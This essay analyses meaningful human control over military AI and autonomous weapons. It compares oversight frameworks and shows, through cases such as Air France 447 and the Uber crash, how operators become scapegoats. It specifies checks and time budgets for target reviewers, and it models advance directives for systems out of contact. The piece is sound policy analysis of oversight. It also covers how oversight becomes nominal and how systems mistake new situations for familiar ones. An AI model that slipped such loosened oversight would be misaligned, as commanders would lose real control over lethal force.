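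On this account, control can come from earlier decisions, so nobody has to make one just before each attack. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that today's commanders understand autonomous weapons well enough for that. They also leave open whose reasons the system should track and how reliably it must do so. Control doesn't guarantee good conduct either, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control and is guilty.

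**Appropriate levels of human judgment.** The US standard is a requirement for designers. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, weapons "will be designed to allow" commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement. A weapon could meet that requirement even if the unit using it gives nobody time to judge. The department separately requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to use "appropriate care" and follow the law. The directive does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when the current version came out.

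A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" this judgement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. An auditor would then have to look at what people did with a system as well as what its design allowed. A Senate text published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would also make it policy to maximise the use of autonomy and AI under "continuous and rigorous human oversight". The US wording can cover both missile defence and a strike planned for weeks, but it does not help two officers who disagree about what is appropriate.

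Devitt proposes thinking about command instead of control. Commanders answer for what their soldiers do without directing every movement, and Devitt argues that they could answer for machines in a similar way if they decide beforehand, with expert advice and without time pressure, what the machines may do. Commanders would need additional skills for this: reasoning about complex hypothetical situations and probabilities, knowing what makes a system halt, and interpreting its reports, including its measures of confidence.

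The comparison with soldiers is limited because a soldier can refuse an unlawful order or see that a plan no longer makes sense, whereas the machine will carry out whatever the commander authorised. Devitt leaves each country to decide how much training is enough. The account also offers less guidance on staff such as target reviewers, who neither command nor operate the system.

| | Article 36 | Tracking and tracing | US directive | Devitt's command |
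| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who | Operators and planners | At least one designer or user | Commanders and operators | The commander |
| What they must know | The target, its surroundings and the effects | What the system can do, and that they answer for it | How to read the interface | Likely outcomes, with expert advice |
| Time to decide | No figure | No figure | No figure | Before the mission |
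| Power over the attack | To start it | Through a system that responds to human reasons | To exercise "appropriate" judgement | To authorise and limit it beforehand |
| Competence | Not specified | Training, but no standard | Training | A list of skills, but no standard |

Human Rights Watch told the UN talks that how states describe the human role matters more than the term they choose. The table supports that view. None of the accounts gives a number of minutes or a pass mark, so a drafter who adopts any of these phrases still has to write the specification.

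### Responsibility and the misplaced blame of operators

Devitt sets out the conditions for moral responsibility in more detail in an earlier chapter on civilian harm. Devitt (2022), in *Bad, mad, and cooked*, requires three things of a person before others can blame them:

1. Autonomy. The decision is the person's own. Coercion removes autonomy, and Devitt thinks persuasive software can undermine it too, by giving reasons that are incomplete or simplified to win agreement.
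2. Knowledge. The person knows the circumstances, including what the AI is doing and how well. People who were misinformed are not to blame unless they kept themselves uninformed.
3. Capacity to act. The person can do what they intend while it still makes a difference.

A soldier who deliberately kills civilians is a "bad apple", and one who has lost the ability to make sound decisions is a "mad apple". Devitt adds the "cooked apple", a good soldier who works in a system that takes away these conditions and who then gets the blame, or blames themselves. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the same problem to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

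Elish's cases show how different conditions can be missing. In 1979, the control room at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank. Operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but Elish concludes that the operators had too little information and authority to correct the problem.

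The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had the authority and, in principle, enough time to save the aircraft. In 2009, ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic about four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The two junior pilots had flown mostly highly automated aircraft and had little practice flying manually. The stall warning also misled them, because it stopped when the angle of attack became extreme and started again whenever a pilot began to correct it.

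Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, only the pilot can have failed when the handover goes wrong. A ministry would create the same problem if it approved targeting software on the condition that a human confirms every strike, without testing the software and the human together.

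Operators may share the fault. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the year before, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off. The car did not sound an alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. According to Devitt, the driver was on the phone and could otherwise have seen Herzberg. The driver was held criminally liable, but Uber was not. The driver was at fault, but so was Uber's reliance on one person to stay alert for hundreds of uneventful miles. Researchers have known that attention declines during long periods of monitoring since the 1940s, when naval radar operators prompted work on the problem.

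Devitt's military example is the 2015 US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. Twelve of the 16 personnel involved, including a general, received punishments such as reprimands, retraining or removal from command. But Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, never got an answer when it asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible.

Operators do not always get the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the public blamed the computer. Elish attributes this partly to timing, since the accidents became widely known nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. A force that wants to assign blame fairly should therefore secure its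 logs before anyone gives a public account of an incident.

### Testing a right of veto

Many rules give a person a formal right to refuse a strike. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes a situation in which a commander could hardly use this right. An Australian commander receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI model, with a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's analysts have spent 16 hours studying the target, but the commander has never met them. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice.

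The commander asks the legal officer whose standard applies, asks the ally's analysts a question and authorises the strike. The strike goes well, and the commander thinks about it for the next six months.

Of Devitt's three conditions, the right to refuse helps most with autonomy, and the article reminds readers that they can say no. That right does not add to the commander's knowledge, because everything they know about the target comes from the ally, including the answer to the one question they had time to ask. Capacity is also limited, since the commander cannot get a second source in 90 seconds. Refusing would have been as much of a guess as approving. The good result does not change this, because the commander would have done the same if the target had been a school.

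A veto can satisfy all three conditions if the person has separate information, time to use it and no reason to fear the consequences of refusing. What happens if the person does nothing also matters. In The Cove's example, there is no strike unless the person responds. If a system attacks unless someone objects, an overloaded or distracted person approves the attack by default. "Veto" can describe both arrangements, so the framework should state which one it means.

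Some people remain responsible even when an operator has a veto but no real chance to use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. An officer who knows that 90 seconds is too short to use the veto properly and never reports it therefore keeps some responsibility, though whoever set that limit has more.

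### The specification

The form below has one field for each thing that can be missing. The example is for a reviewer at a headquarters who checks fixed targets, and its figures are placeholders.

| Field | Example entry | What would show that it is met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | The duty target reviewer, one named officer per shift | Testers ask everyone in the chain who does this check and always get the same name |
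| Decision | Whether this building is in military use now | The reviewer can say what finding would change the answer |
| Independent information | Imagery less than 30 days old and a search of public maps | Testers plant a false entry in the target database, and these sources expose it |
| Time | 60 minutes, and more on request | Logs from the busiest hours show 60 minutes, and reviewers catch as many planted errors then as in quiet hours |
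| Power to refuse or stop | A refusal holds the target until a named superior overrides it in writing | In unannounced trials, every refused target stays off the strike list |
| Competence | A test with right and wrong recommendations, repeated after software updates | The reviewer rejects enough of the wrong ones and accepts enough of the right ones |
| Record | Sources opened, reasons, time taken and any override | An outside investigator can work out what the reviewer knew |

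If a field fails its test, the framework should stop counting the human as a safeguard. Safety calculations should assume that the human catches no errors, and investigators should be reluctant to blame them for missing one.

**Person and decision.** A drafter needs a separate form for each point on the decision map where the framework relies on a person. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that military decisions have no single decision maker, and cites an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages. "Approve the target" is a poor entry for the decision field because it combines several questions: whether the target is military, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the weapon and timing are right. A reviewer may have good information on one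 of these and none on the others.

The **independent information** field becomes harder to fill in as software combines more sources. If a program merges drone video with intercepted calls, a reviewer who watches the video can catch a mistake in the merging but not a faulty camera. The entry should list the errors the second source could reveal. The Cove suggests that legal officers ask whether a target is lawful based on the verification they hold "independent of the AI". It also suggests that operators read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and where the data came from, and that the commander repeat each item. This exchange would reveal missing details, but it would prove only that the commander heard the score.

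**Time.** Devitt notes that training can speed up practised responses, up to a point, but not careful deliberation. The time allowed for review should be based on a trial. For example, testers could give reviewers files with planted errors and allow 10, 30, 60 or 90 minutes per file. If reviewers catch 40 percent of errors in 10 minutes, 85 percent in 60 and 86 percent in 90, 60 minutes is a defensible figure. One of The Cove's questions for legal officers, what they would ask if they had ten more seconds, is also a useful check in live operations. If they often name something that could change the decision, the time is too short.

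**Power to refuse or stop.** If nobody in a unit has refused a target for months, the targets may all have been sound, or the reviewers may be afraid to refuse. Planting errors among the proposed targets can show which is true. Also worth checking are whether a refusal requires a written explanation when an approval takes one click, and whether reviewers who refuse often get worse assignments. If the person is supposed to stop a weapon after launch, the entry must state how long the stop command takes to reach the weapon.

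**Competence.** The Air France crash shows why people can lose the skills they qualified in without anyone noticing. Reviewers who only confirm software output will get worse at doing the work themselves, so the test should include some cases without the software. Passing a general course on AI is weak evidence that someone can spot a wrong recommendation from this system.

A log can record which files someone opened, but not whether they felt able to object. Devitt proposes adding questions about responsibility to an established interview method in which researchers take people through a decision they made. The interviewer asks them when they felt free to apply their own considerations, capable of deciding and responsible for the result, and when they did not.

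These answers describe feelings, which can be wrong, so they are most useful alongside logs and trials. If an officer feels responsible at a point where the logs show they couldn't change anything, the unit has probably found a future crumple zone. The tracing condition fails if an officer doesn't feel responsible for a decision that the form assigns to them. Both problems are easy to discover in an exercise.

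The framework should also say who outside the unit can read the records. The June 2026 US memorandum puts accountability for military AI in the chain of command, not with external regulators, according to an introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations. The people who set the time limits could therefore be the only ones who see their effects.

### A time budget for reviewers

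At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets, as reported by Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. A unit can check this for itself with simple arithmetic. The average time available for each case is:

reviewers on duty × minutes in the period ÷ number of cases

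If software and analysts nominate 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 20 reviewers are always on duty, each nomination gets an average of 28.8 minutes of reviewer time (20 × 1,440 minutes ÷ 1,000). With five reviewers, it gets 7.2 minutes. If a proper check takes 60 minutes, about 42 reviewers must be on duty at all times (60,000 minutes ÷ 1,440).

Forty-two posts are enough only if nobody takes a break and nominations arrive evenly. Filling them in eight-hour shifts requires 126 people, not counting cover for days off. If reviewers can spend only 45 minutes of each hour on reviews, the number of posts rises to 56. If 400 of the nominations arrive within six hours, 42 reviewers working without breaks will finish 252 and leave 148 waiting. Commanders will then be under pressure to shorten the checks.

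A unit with 20 reviewers and a 60-minute check has four choices:

| Choice | What it means here | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add people | 22 more reviewers on duty | Recruiting and training them |
| Cut volume | 480 nominations a day | 520 targets wait |
| Rank cases by risk | 376 full checks, and 10 minutes for each of the other 624 | Errors among the cases ranked as low risk |
| Automate | Software checks everything, and people review what it flags | The errors that the software misses |

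Adding people makes a review safer only if they are competent and have independent information. Another 22 officers reading the same outdated record would slow the review without making it much safer.

Reviewers have less to check during a war when many of the targets are fixed, because they can check those in advance. A full check of 1,000 buildings takes 1,000 hours, so five reviewers working 40 hours a week could finish it in five weeks before a war. On the day of the strikes, seven reviewers on duty around the clock could spend ten minutes on each building looking for recent changes. The large number of targets struck on the first day in Iran doesn't show that proper checks were impossible, because planners had prepared many of those targets before the war.

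For a reviewer, the risk of a case is the chance and consequences of a mistake. Before the war with Iran, staff reportedly first updated the targets that posed the most direct military threat, which ranks targets by military value instead. A storage building that stands beside a housing estate and has a ten-year-old file is a high-risk case, even if it has little military value. The unit should also give full checks to a random sample of the low-risk cases. Checking a sample of 30 takes 25 extra hours of work, and such checks are the only way to find out whether the ranking is right.

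Automation is a legitimate choice if someone states its drawbacks. For example, if software flags eight of the ten wrong records in a target list, two wrong targets go undetected. A commander who relies on that software should sign a statement acknowledging this, and a lawyer should decide whether the arrangement still meets the duty to take all feasible precautions.

Many units will be tempted to do none of these things and keep the 1,000 nominations, the 20 reviewers and the rule that a human approves every target. If they do, the records will list 1,000 human approvals, even though reviewers had less than half the time they needed for each case.

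### The objection that human involvement costs lives

Requiring more human involvement can lead to more deaths by slowing the response to an attack. If a launcher fires a rocket at a town every ten minutes, a one-hour check allows six more rockets. Van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons why armed forces want autonomy: an enemy may jam the link to the operator, events may move too fast for remote control, and there may be too few operators for the machines. They also warn that a badly defined ban on weapons without meaningful human control could irresponsibly restrict the states that accept it while their enemies remain unrestricted.

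Human judgement is also unreliable, particularly after hours of fighting. Ramos (2026) acknowledges this in the title of *We Shot the Wrong People* but still argues for human judgement. The essay opens 20 hours into a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which Ramos's own platoon took part. Supporters of autonomy could reasonably draw the opposite conclusion from the same firefight.

One reply to the objection about delay is that many targets are not urgent. The school at Minab had been standing for years, and taking an hour to check it would have had almost no effect on the campaign. The missile that hit it destroyed no military target, so speed brought no military advantage in that case. Anyone raising the objection has to make it separately for each type of target and estimate how much harm the delay would do.

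Another reply is that people can decide earlier. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise when it does. Prior control gives people more time to think but less information about the situation than real-time control does. The researchers recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes. In the rocket example, staff could agree beforehand on what counts as a launcher, how close to houses they may strike it and what one quick check must confirm.

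AI can also make the checks faster. Devitt cites an analysis by the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. The Center identified four ways AI could give a person better information in the time they already have: alerting crews to civilians who have just entered the area, detecting changes since the estimate of civilian harm, flagging that a tracked vehicle may be the wrong one, and recognising protected symbols such as a red cross.

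These replies are convincing for planned strikes and for many urgent ones. They are weaker when soldiers are under fire and the only available check would take longer than they can hold out. Both sides currently rely on examples that suit them. Exercises that run the same attacks with and without a particular check could provide the missing figures and narrow the disagreement.

When a ship's gun is defending against a missile that will hit in a few seconds, the time recorded in the specification's time field will be too short for anyone to judge the target. Adding an approval button would create a crumple zone, with the operator blamed for a decision they had no time to make, and might lose the ship. The specification therefore has to name the commander who decides earlier to switch the system to automatic, knowing what else is in the air and on the water, and who sets the limits within which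 it may fire.

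## Authorising actions in advance when no one can intervene in time

A captain who switches a ship's gun to automatic has already decided what it may shoot at. Devitt's advance control directive is a written decision of that kind, covering a stated period when people cannot intervene. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship and software that counters cyberattacks.

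Devitt says that if using a weapon that selects its own targets is justified, a directive should include the justification so that others can scrutinise it. Devitt doesn't defend any particular weapon of this kind, and uses Australia as a case study, although Australia has not committed to the idea.

### Three problems of tempo

Devitt describes three situations in which people cannot follow what autonomous systems do, and proposes a way to prepare for each in simulation.

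Many systems may act at once. If each of 50 drones makes one decision a minute, a supervisor who needs ten seconds per decision can check only six of those 50 decisions. Devitt proposes that planners break down the swarm's decisions beforehand, simulate them at high speed under many risks, and use the range of results to write guidance. For example, a team could run a mission 1,000 times and study the 30 runs in which a drone left its area. Planners also need to simulate overlapping systems together, because two swarms that behave well separately may not when they share airspace.

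A system may act too fast for anyone to intervene. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds. Slowed to one-sixtieth of normal speed, the engagement lasts ten minutes, so a commander and a lawyer can pause at each step and ask what the sensors detected and what else it might have been. Devitt recommends slowing down fast operations in this way, including the probabilistic reasoning behind each decision.

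A system may also act too slowly to hold anyone's attention, as a surveillance vessel does when nothing happens for days. Devitt would speed up the simulation until people can judge the vessel's behaviour. It would be better to skip the empty hours and show encounters at normal speed, because a uniform speed-up could make the encounters too short to follow. At 500 times normal speed, a 21-day patrol lasts about an hour, but a ten-minute encounter with a fishing boat lasts 1.2 seconds. Devitt suggests something similar for the logs of real voyages, which could condense uneventful periods and highlight changes.

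There is little direct evidence that changing a simulation's speed improves people's judgement. The closest evidence comes from flight training. In *Teaching high-performance skills using above-real-time training*, 24 qualified F-16 pilots practised in a simulator at normal speed or up to twice as fast. Those who trained at the faster speeds later performed an emergency procedure more accurately in real time. However, Crane, Knighten and Culpepper found no significant differences in test results when novices learned a level turn at different speeds. Both experiments measured flying skill, whereas a commander has to judge whether a machine's behaviour is acceptable. A force could test whether speed affects that judgement by planting errors in a simulated patrol and comparing how many errors people find at each speed.

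### Planning through the eight functions of command

Advance control planning produces a directive. Devitt takes the eight functions of command from military historian Martin van Creveld's *Command in War* (1985) and divides each between people before the mission and the system during it.

| Function | People, before the mission | The system, during the mission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Collect information on forces, weather and terrain | Compile past data and likely conditions | Collects current data and identifies differences from the directive's baseline |
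| 2. Store, filter and display it | Build a digital copy of the area and the systems | Processes data with the components that the directive requires |
| 3. Assess the situation | Assess scenarios at normal, fast and slow tempo | Compares sensor data with those scenarios |
| 4. Analyse objectives and alternatives | Try different methods in simulation | Uses a method from the directive, given current data |
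| 5. Decide | Set the options and the conditions that trigger them | Applies them as things change, for instance after losing fuel |
| 6. Plan | Set the sequence of actions | Carries out the sequence |
| 7. Send orders and check that recipients understand | Send simulated orders and check how the system interprets them | Carries out the orders within its limits |
| 8. Monitor and repeat | Adjust the limits after each simulation | Records its actions and reports when contact resumes |

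The planning team includes the commander, legal advisers, and experts in simulation, decision-making, the technology and operations. Devitt expects the team's orders to be more analytical than orders to people, with many more options and authorised paths. The orders will also reflect the commander's attitude to risk. A commander might send a small drone, but not a crewed aircraft, close to an enemy for valuable pictures.

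Two of the functions change more than the table suggests. A human subordinate can ask what an order means, but the team can learn how a machine interprets one only by testing its behaviour in many situations. Monitoring normally lets a commander change orders during an operation. Under a directive, nobody can do that until contact resumes, and lessons from the record may help only with the next mission.

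### The commander who signs

In Devitt's account, the commander who signs must be able to reason about hypothetical situations and probabilities and interpret a machine's reports. Devitt also requires the commander to know the system's logic, manoeuvres and backups, convey intent to machines, and understand how human and machine actions affect each other.

Temperament matters too. Courage in the face of danger is less important for someone who plans in a simulator, but the courage to accept responsibility is still essential. Devitt adds openness to other people's expertise and the patience to spend many hours on details. This profile is plausible, but a force should check whether officers who fit it write better directives.

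Learning to use probabilities is one example of work that should be done in advance. Devitt cites research suggesting that information about uncertainty can delay urgent decisions, and that training without time pressure helps people decide faster later.

The officer who signs the authorisation needs detailed knowledge of the system. More senior officers need a summary of its main decision points and limits. Devitt suggests that the higher commander should accept ultimate responsibility for deploying the system. The summary must therefore include the exceptions, or a senior officer could have to answer for an action they had no chance to foresee.

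### A surveillance vessel out of contact

In a hypothetical example, an unarmed vessel spends 21 days looking for illegal fishing. It may be out of contact for up to 72 hours, so it has to avoid collisions by itself. By contrast, Devitt reports that a remote operator takes over when the Bluebottle, a real uncrewed surveillance vessel made by Ocius, has to avoid a collision.

Devitt lists nine indicative contents for a directive and leaves the details to each country. The entries below are invented.

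| Heading | Entry for the vessel |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Capability | Seven metres long, sail and solar power, top speed 5 knots. Radar, cameras, two position systems and two emergency beacons. The radar can miss small wooden boats in high waves |
| 2. Operational context | Peacetime, open sea, waves up to 4 metres, with a support ship no more than 24 hours away |
| 3. Missions and limits | Detect, follow and record ships inside a marked area for 21 days, with no more than 72 hours between contacts |
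| 4. Governance | Collision rules, the law of the sea and national surveillance law, with the legal adviser's name and the date of the advice |
| 5. Commander's goals, risk preferences and values | Protect life first, then stay out of foreign waters, then save the vessel, then collect data |
| 6. Responsibility | The manufacturer answers for navigation functions, the commander for the area and orders, and the watch officer for acting on reports |
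| 7. Safety | Show lights at night, stay at least 500 metres from other vessels where possible, and always follow the collision rules |
| 8. Damage and retrieval | Activate both beacons. If people board, lock the controls and do nothing that could injure them |
| 9. Records | Log position, sensor readings, course changes and the rule behind each change, and send a summary when contact resumes |

Planning is as much about what a system will not do as what it will do, according to Devitt. This vessel must not:

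- go within 50 nautical miles of a foreign coast
- enter protected reefs or water less than 50 metres deep
- follow a ship out of the patrol area
- block or touch another vessel
- change its own rules during the patrol

The 50-mile limit is meant to keep a disabled vessel out of territorial waters, which normally extend 12 nautical miles from the coast, until help arrives. A vessel that loses its steering in a 1.5-knot current drifts 36 miles in a day, so if the support ship takes a day to arrive, the limit has to be at least 48 miles. If the beacon fails as well, nobody may notice for 72 hours, and the vessel could drift 144 miles before help reaches its last known position. The commander could allow for this by moving the limit to 156 miles, shortening the time between contacts or fitting a second beacon, which this directive requires.

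The directive also has to define "stop", because a vessel that merely turns off its motor will drift.

| What happens | What the vessel does |
| --- | --- |
| 72 hours pass without contact | Ends surveillance and sails to an agreed meeting point |
| Its position systems disagree by more than a mile | Ends surveillance and steers by compass towards open water |
| Its battery falls below 30 percent | Turns off everything except navigation, safety and communications, and sails to the meeting point |
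| A situation matches no scenario in the directive | Ends surveillance, keeps clear of other vessels and tries to make contact |
| Its steering fails | Activates the beacons and warns nearby ships that it cannot manoeuvre |
| It detects people in distress | Ends surveillance, alerts nearby ships and coastal stations by radio, and stays close until rescuers arrive |

Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should help a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens if helping reveals the vessel's location, but does not answer. Under this directive, the vessel helps anyone, because the commander has put life first. An adversary could fake a distress call to find the vessel, and the commander accepts that risk. The lawyer still has to advise on how the duty to help people at sea applies to a vessel with nobody aboard.

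### When the system uses force

The directive for a gun that defends a ship against missiles needs the same nine headings, but the entries are harder to write. The surveillance vessel can usually withdraw when the situation is unclear, but the gun has no safe default. If it holds fire, a missile could sink the ship, and if it fires, it could kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. The directive has to state how much of each risk the commander accepts.

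The heading for missions and limits must now include a target profile. The profile might cover anything that approaches the ship faster than 200 metres a second. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres a second and could match that profile, so it also needs a height limit. A friendly jet flying low could still match, so the commander might allow automatic fire only in a sector closed to friendly aircraft, and only for ten minutes at a time. The profile should also be tailored to the enemy, because the criteria in the 2003 Tornado case were too broad.

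The operational context entry must also list friendly aircraft and vessels nearby, and launching a helicopter might end the authorisation. The responsibility entry must name the officer who switches the gun to automatic and state which orders could cause it to fire. In 2003, an order only to get ready caused a weapon to fire and shoot down an F/A-18.

A high confidence score should not be enough to justify firing. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports 95 percent confidence that it has detected an enemy truck when it is pointed at cardboard cut-outs. The score measures how well the data fits the sensor's model, and an enemy can exploit this.

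Wood (2026) suggests several ways to narrow what a weapon can hit. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users could keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it out at night when farmers are unlikely to be working. They could also limit its range, set it to switch off after an hour, or require several sensors to agree. Wood rules out systems that learn in the field, because people would lose control over the rules they had set.

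For Wood, human control depends on whether people set those rules competently, not on whether they watch each shot. This is a reasonable account of control, but an attack can be under human control and still be unlawful. By this standard, someone who uses the anti-tank weapon knowing it might hit a bulldozer is still in control of it. Wood accepts that other legal and ethical principles may forbid this, so a directive needs legal approval of its limits as well as a competent signatory.

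### Rules of engagement and preset defences

Armed forces already authorise force in advance through rules of engagement, which specify when and how people may use it. Devitt expects directives to connect with these rules. People can interpret a rule, ask about it or notice that it doesn't fit the situation, and headquarters can send them a new one. But a machine out of contact has only the version it left with, so its directive has to settle much of what rules of engagement leave to judgement. The directive should also expire quickly in case those rules change.

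Preset defences are a closer precedent. Wood points to anti-missile systems and to active protection systems, which intercept projectiles approaching a vehicle. Both often work without a person approving or supervising each engagement. Wood argues that Article 36's proposal to require direct human control over individual attacks would prohibit them.

Wood is right that the requirement conflicts with existing practice if it means approving every shot. But these defences typically protect a particular ship or vehicle against fast objects that few civilian things resemble. They are a poor precedent for a week of hunting tanks across farmland, though a good one for ten minutes of automatic fire around a ship. Wood also expects precautions to become more extensive as the time and distance between launch and impact increase.

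Human decisions made on the spot can also go badly wrong. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Investigators called the commanding officer's decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes crews under added stress after drones and missiles arrived earlier than expected. The Department of Defense also blamed a lack of joint training between the cruiser and its carrier group. Better preparation might have helped, but an automatic system acting on the same misidentification would probably have fired too.

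### The record of medical directives

Advance care directives, the medical model Devitt uses, have a poor record. *Advance Directives/Care Planning* (Morrison, 2020) reviewed 30 years of work and found that more than 1,660 studies had produced only limited, low-quality evidence that planning changed outcomes. Two-thirds of US adults had no directive.

Doctors and hospitals had tried to fix each flaw. Forms could not cover every illness, so patients named someone to decide for them. Hospitals made the forms electronic because staff could not find them, and planners repeated the conversations because preferences changed. None of these fixes consistently gave patients more of the care they wanted. Morrison argues that people cannot fully anticipate a real decision, since a dying patient may, for example, want to live long enough to attend a wedding.

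*What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (Morrison, Meier and Arnold, 2021) describes eight steps that successful planning depends on, from patients knowing what they would want to hospitals providing the resources. If each step worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all eight would work only 43 percent of the time. The paper also cites five large trials that found no meaningful benefit, including one with 12,479 nursing home residents.

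Other specialists disagree about what to do next. Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues, in *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*, share the disappointment with the research but reject Morrison's conclusion. Newer trials are mixed:

- Wolff, Scerpella and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning, End-of-Life Preferences, and Burdensome Care*, studied 64,915 older patients. Among those with no recorded preferences at the start, 12.0 percent had them a year later in the clinics with a planning programme, compared with 6.6 percent elsewhere. But among seriously ill patients who died, 28.8 percent had potentially burdensome treatment, compared with 20.9 percent. Only 4.6 percent of patients in the programme had a planning conversation with a facilitator, so it is hard to tell how it could have caused the increase.
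- Hickman, Stump and colleagues (2025), in *Outcomes of a Pragmatic Randomized Clinical Trial of an Advance Care Planning*, found no significant difference in hospital transfers between nursing homes with and without a planning programme. Planning conversations reached only 21 percent of residents with dementia.
- Volandes, Bohossian and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Emergency Department-Initiated Video-Enhanced Advance Care Planning on Documentation*, reported better results from planning in emergency departments. Among the 94 patients who died, care matched their goals more closely, with median scores of 10 out of 10 for those who had the planning and 7 for the others.

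The last result suggests that planning may work better close to the decision, but 94 deaths are too few to settle the matter.

Devitt accepts that the medical evidence is a serious warning, but replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for. A machine also won't reconsider the agreement. Using a machine removes some of the eight steps, because software can load a directive and follow it without relying on a busy doctor to find and read it. It does not help people anticipate the situation or know what they will want then, which are the most difficult parts.

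Morrison, Meier and Arnold recommend focusing more on decisions as they arise, with a trusted person speaking for the patient. The military equivalent is to restore contact and ask the commander. A directive should therefore cover only the period when the commander cannot be reached, and the commander should write it for one mission, shortly before it starts.

The medical comparison has a more basic limit, because patients decide what happens to their own bodies while commanders authorise harm to others. Devitt replies that commanders also take risks, since they may be responsible for unlawful harm or suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. These risks give commanders reason to be careful, but they do not replace the consent of the people who may be harmed. The authority to sign a directive has to come from the law and the chain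 of command. Planners can still learn from medicine how to prepare and check one.

### Unforeseen situations and outdated authorisation

Even thorough planning will miss some situations. If a directive covers 99 percent of encounters and the vessel has 200 independent encounters, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will not fit. Withdrawing is a sensible default, provided that the vessel recognises that the directive does not cover the situation. A machine that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one will follow the wrong instruction instead of withdrawing, and Devitt acknowledges that it is very hard to make AI recognise when its judgement is unreliable.

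Detailed plans have the same weakness when people carry them out. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a phased plan nearly led to disaster for British forces. Unlike a commander, who can deviate from such a plan, a machine can adapt only as far as its directive allows. This is a good reason to limit directives to narrow tasks and to reject missions in which unexpected situations are common and the default action could kill someone.

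An authorisation can also become outdated while the machine works perfectly. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each day that one of the directive's assumptions stops being true. The chance that they all still hold is 94 percent after three days, but only 65 percent after 21. The expiry date should therefore depend on how quickly the facts may change, even if the vessel has enough power to continue. Devitt presents the machine's inability to revise a decision as an advantage, but it also makes a firm expiry date more important.

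### Judging proportionality too early

Devitt notes that commanders must judge proportionality themselves in the circumstances, and that lawyers compare their judgement with what a reasonable military commander would decide. A commander who signs a directive on Monday for an attack on Thursday cannot know who will be near the target. Recording the commander's values and risk preferences in the directive doesn't supply that information.

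A commander could judge in advance whether the worst attack that the limits allow would be proportionate. If it would, that judgement also covers less harmful attacks. Ten minutes of automatic fire at sea might pass this test if the surrounding air and water are clear. A week of attacks on tanks would fail if the weapon could strike one beside a crowded farmhouse. The commander could then require a safe distance from buildings, shorten the mission or postpone the decision until someone can see the target.

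The expected military advantage needs a limit too. A tank may be worth attacking while it blocks a road, but not after its crew has surrendered. If the system cannot detect a surrender, the worst case includes an unlawful attack on the crew, and the commander should not authorise the mission.

### Signatures as cover

A directive can protect the institution that writes it without protecting anyone else. Devitt says an explicit contract makes incidents easier to explain and evaluate, and can help limit reputational damage. The prospect of limiting reputational damage could tempt a ministry to care more about getting a directive signed than about the planning behind it.

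In medicine, paperwork can easily become the goal of advance care planning. *An Intervention to Increase Advance Care Planning Among Older Adults With Advanced Cancer* (Volandes, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used documentation as its main measure of success. Documentation rose from 20.8 to 25.3 percent of patients, which doesn't show whether more of them got the care they wanted. In *Serious Illness Conversations in the Emergency Department for Older Adults*, documentation increased, but patients did not report significantly more engagement in planning. Morrison, Meier and Arnold add that in overwhelmed hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, written documents sometimes replaced conversations with patients or their representatives.

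After each mission, a force could therefore measure success by showing the commander what the system did and what was happening around it, then asking whether they would have authorised each important action. It should not measure success by the number of directives signed. Someone outside the unit should review the commander's answers, because a commander may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

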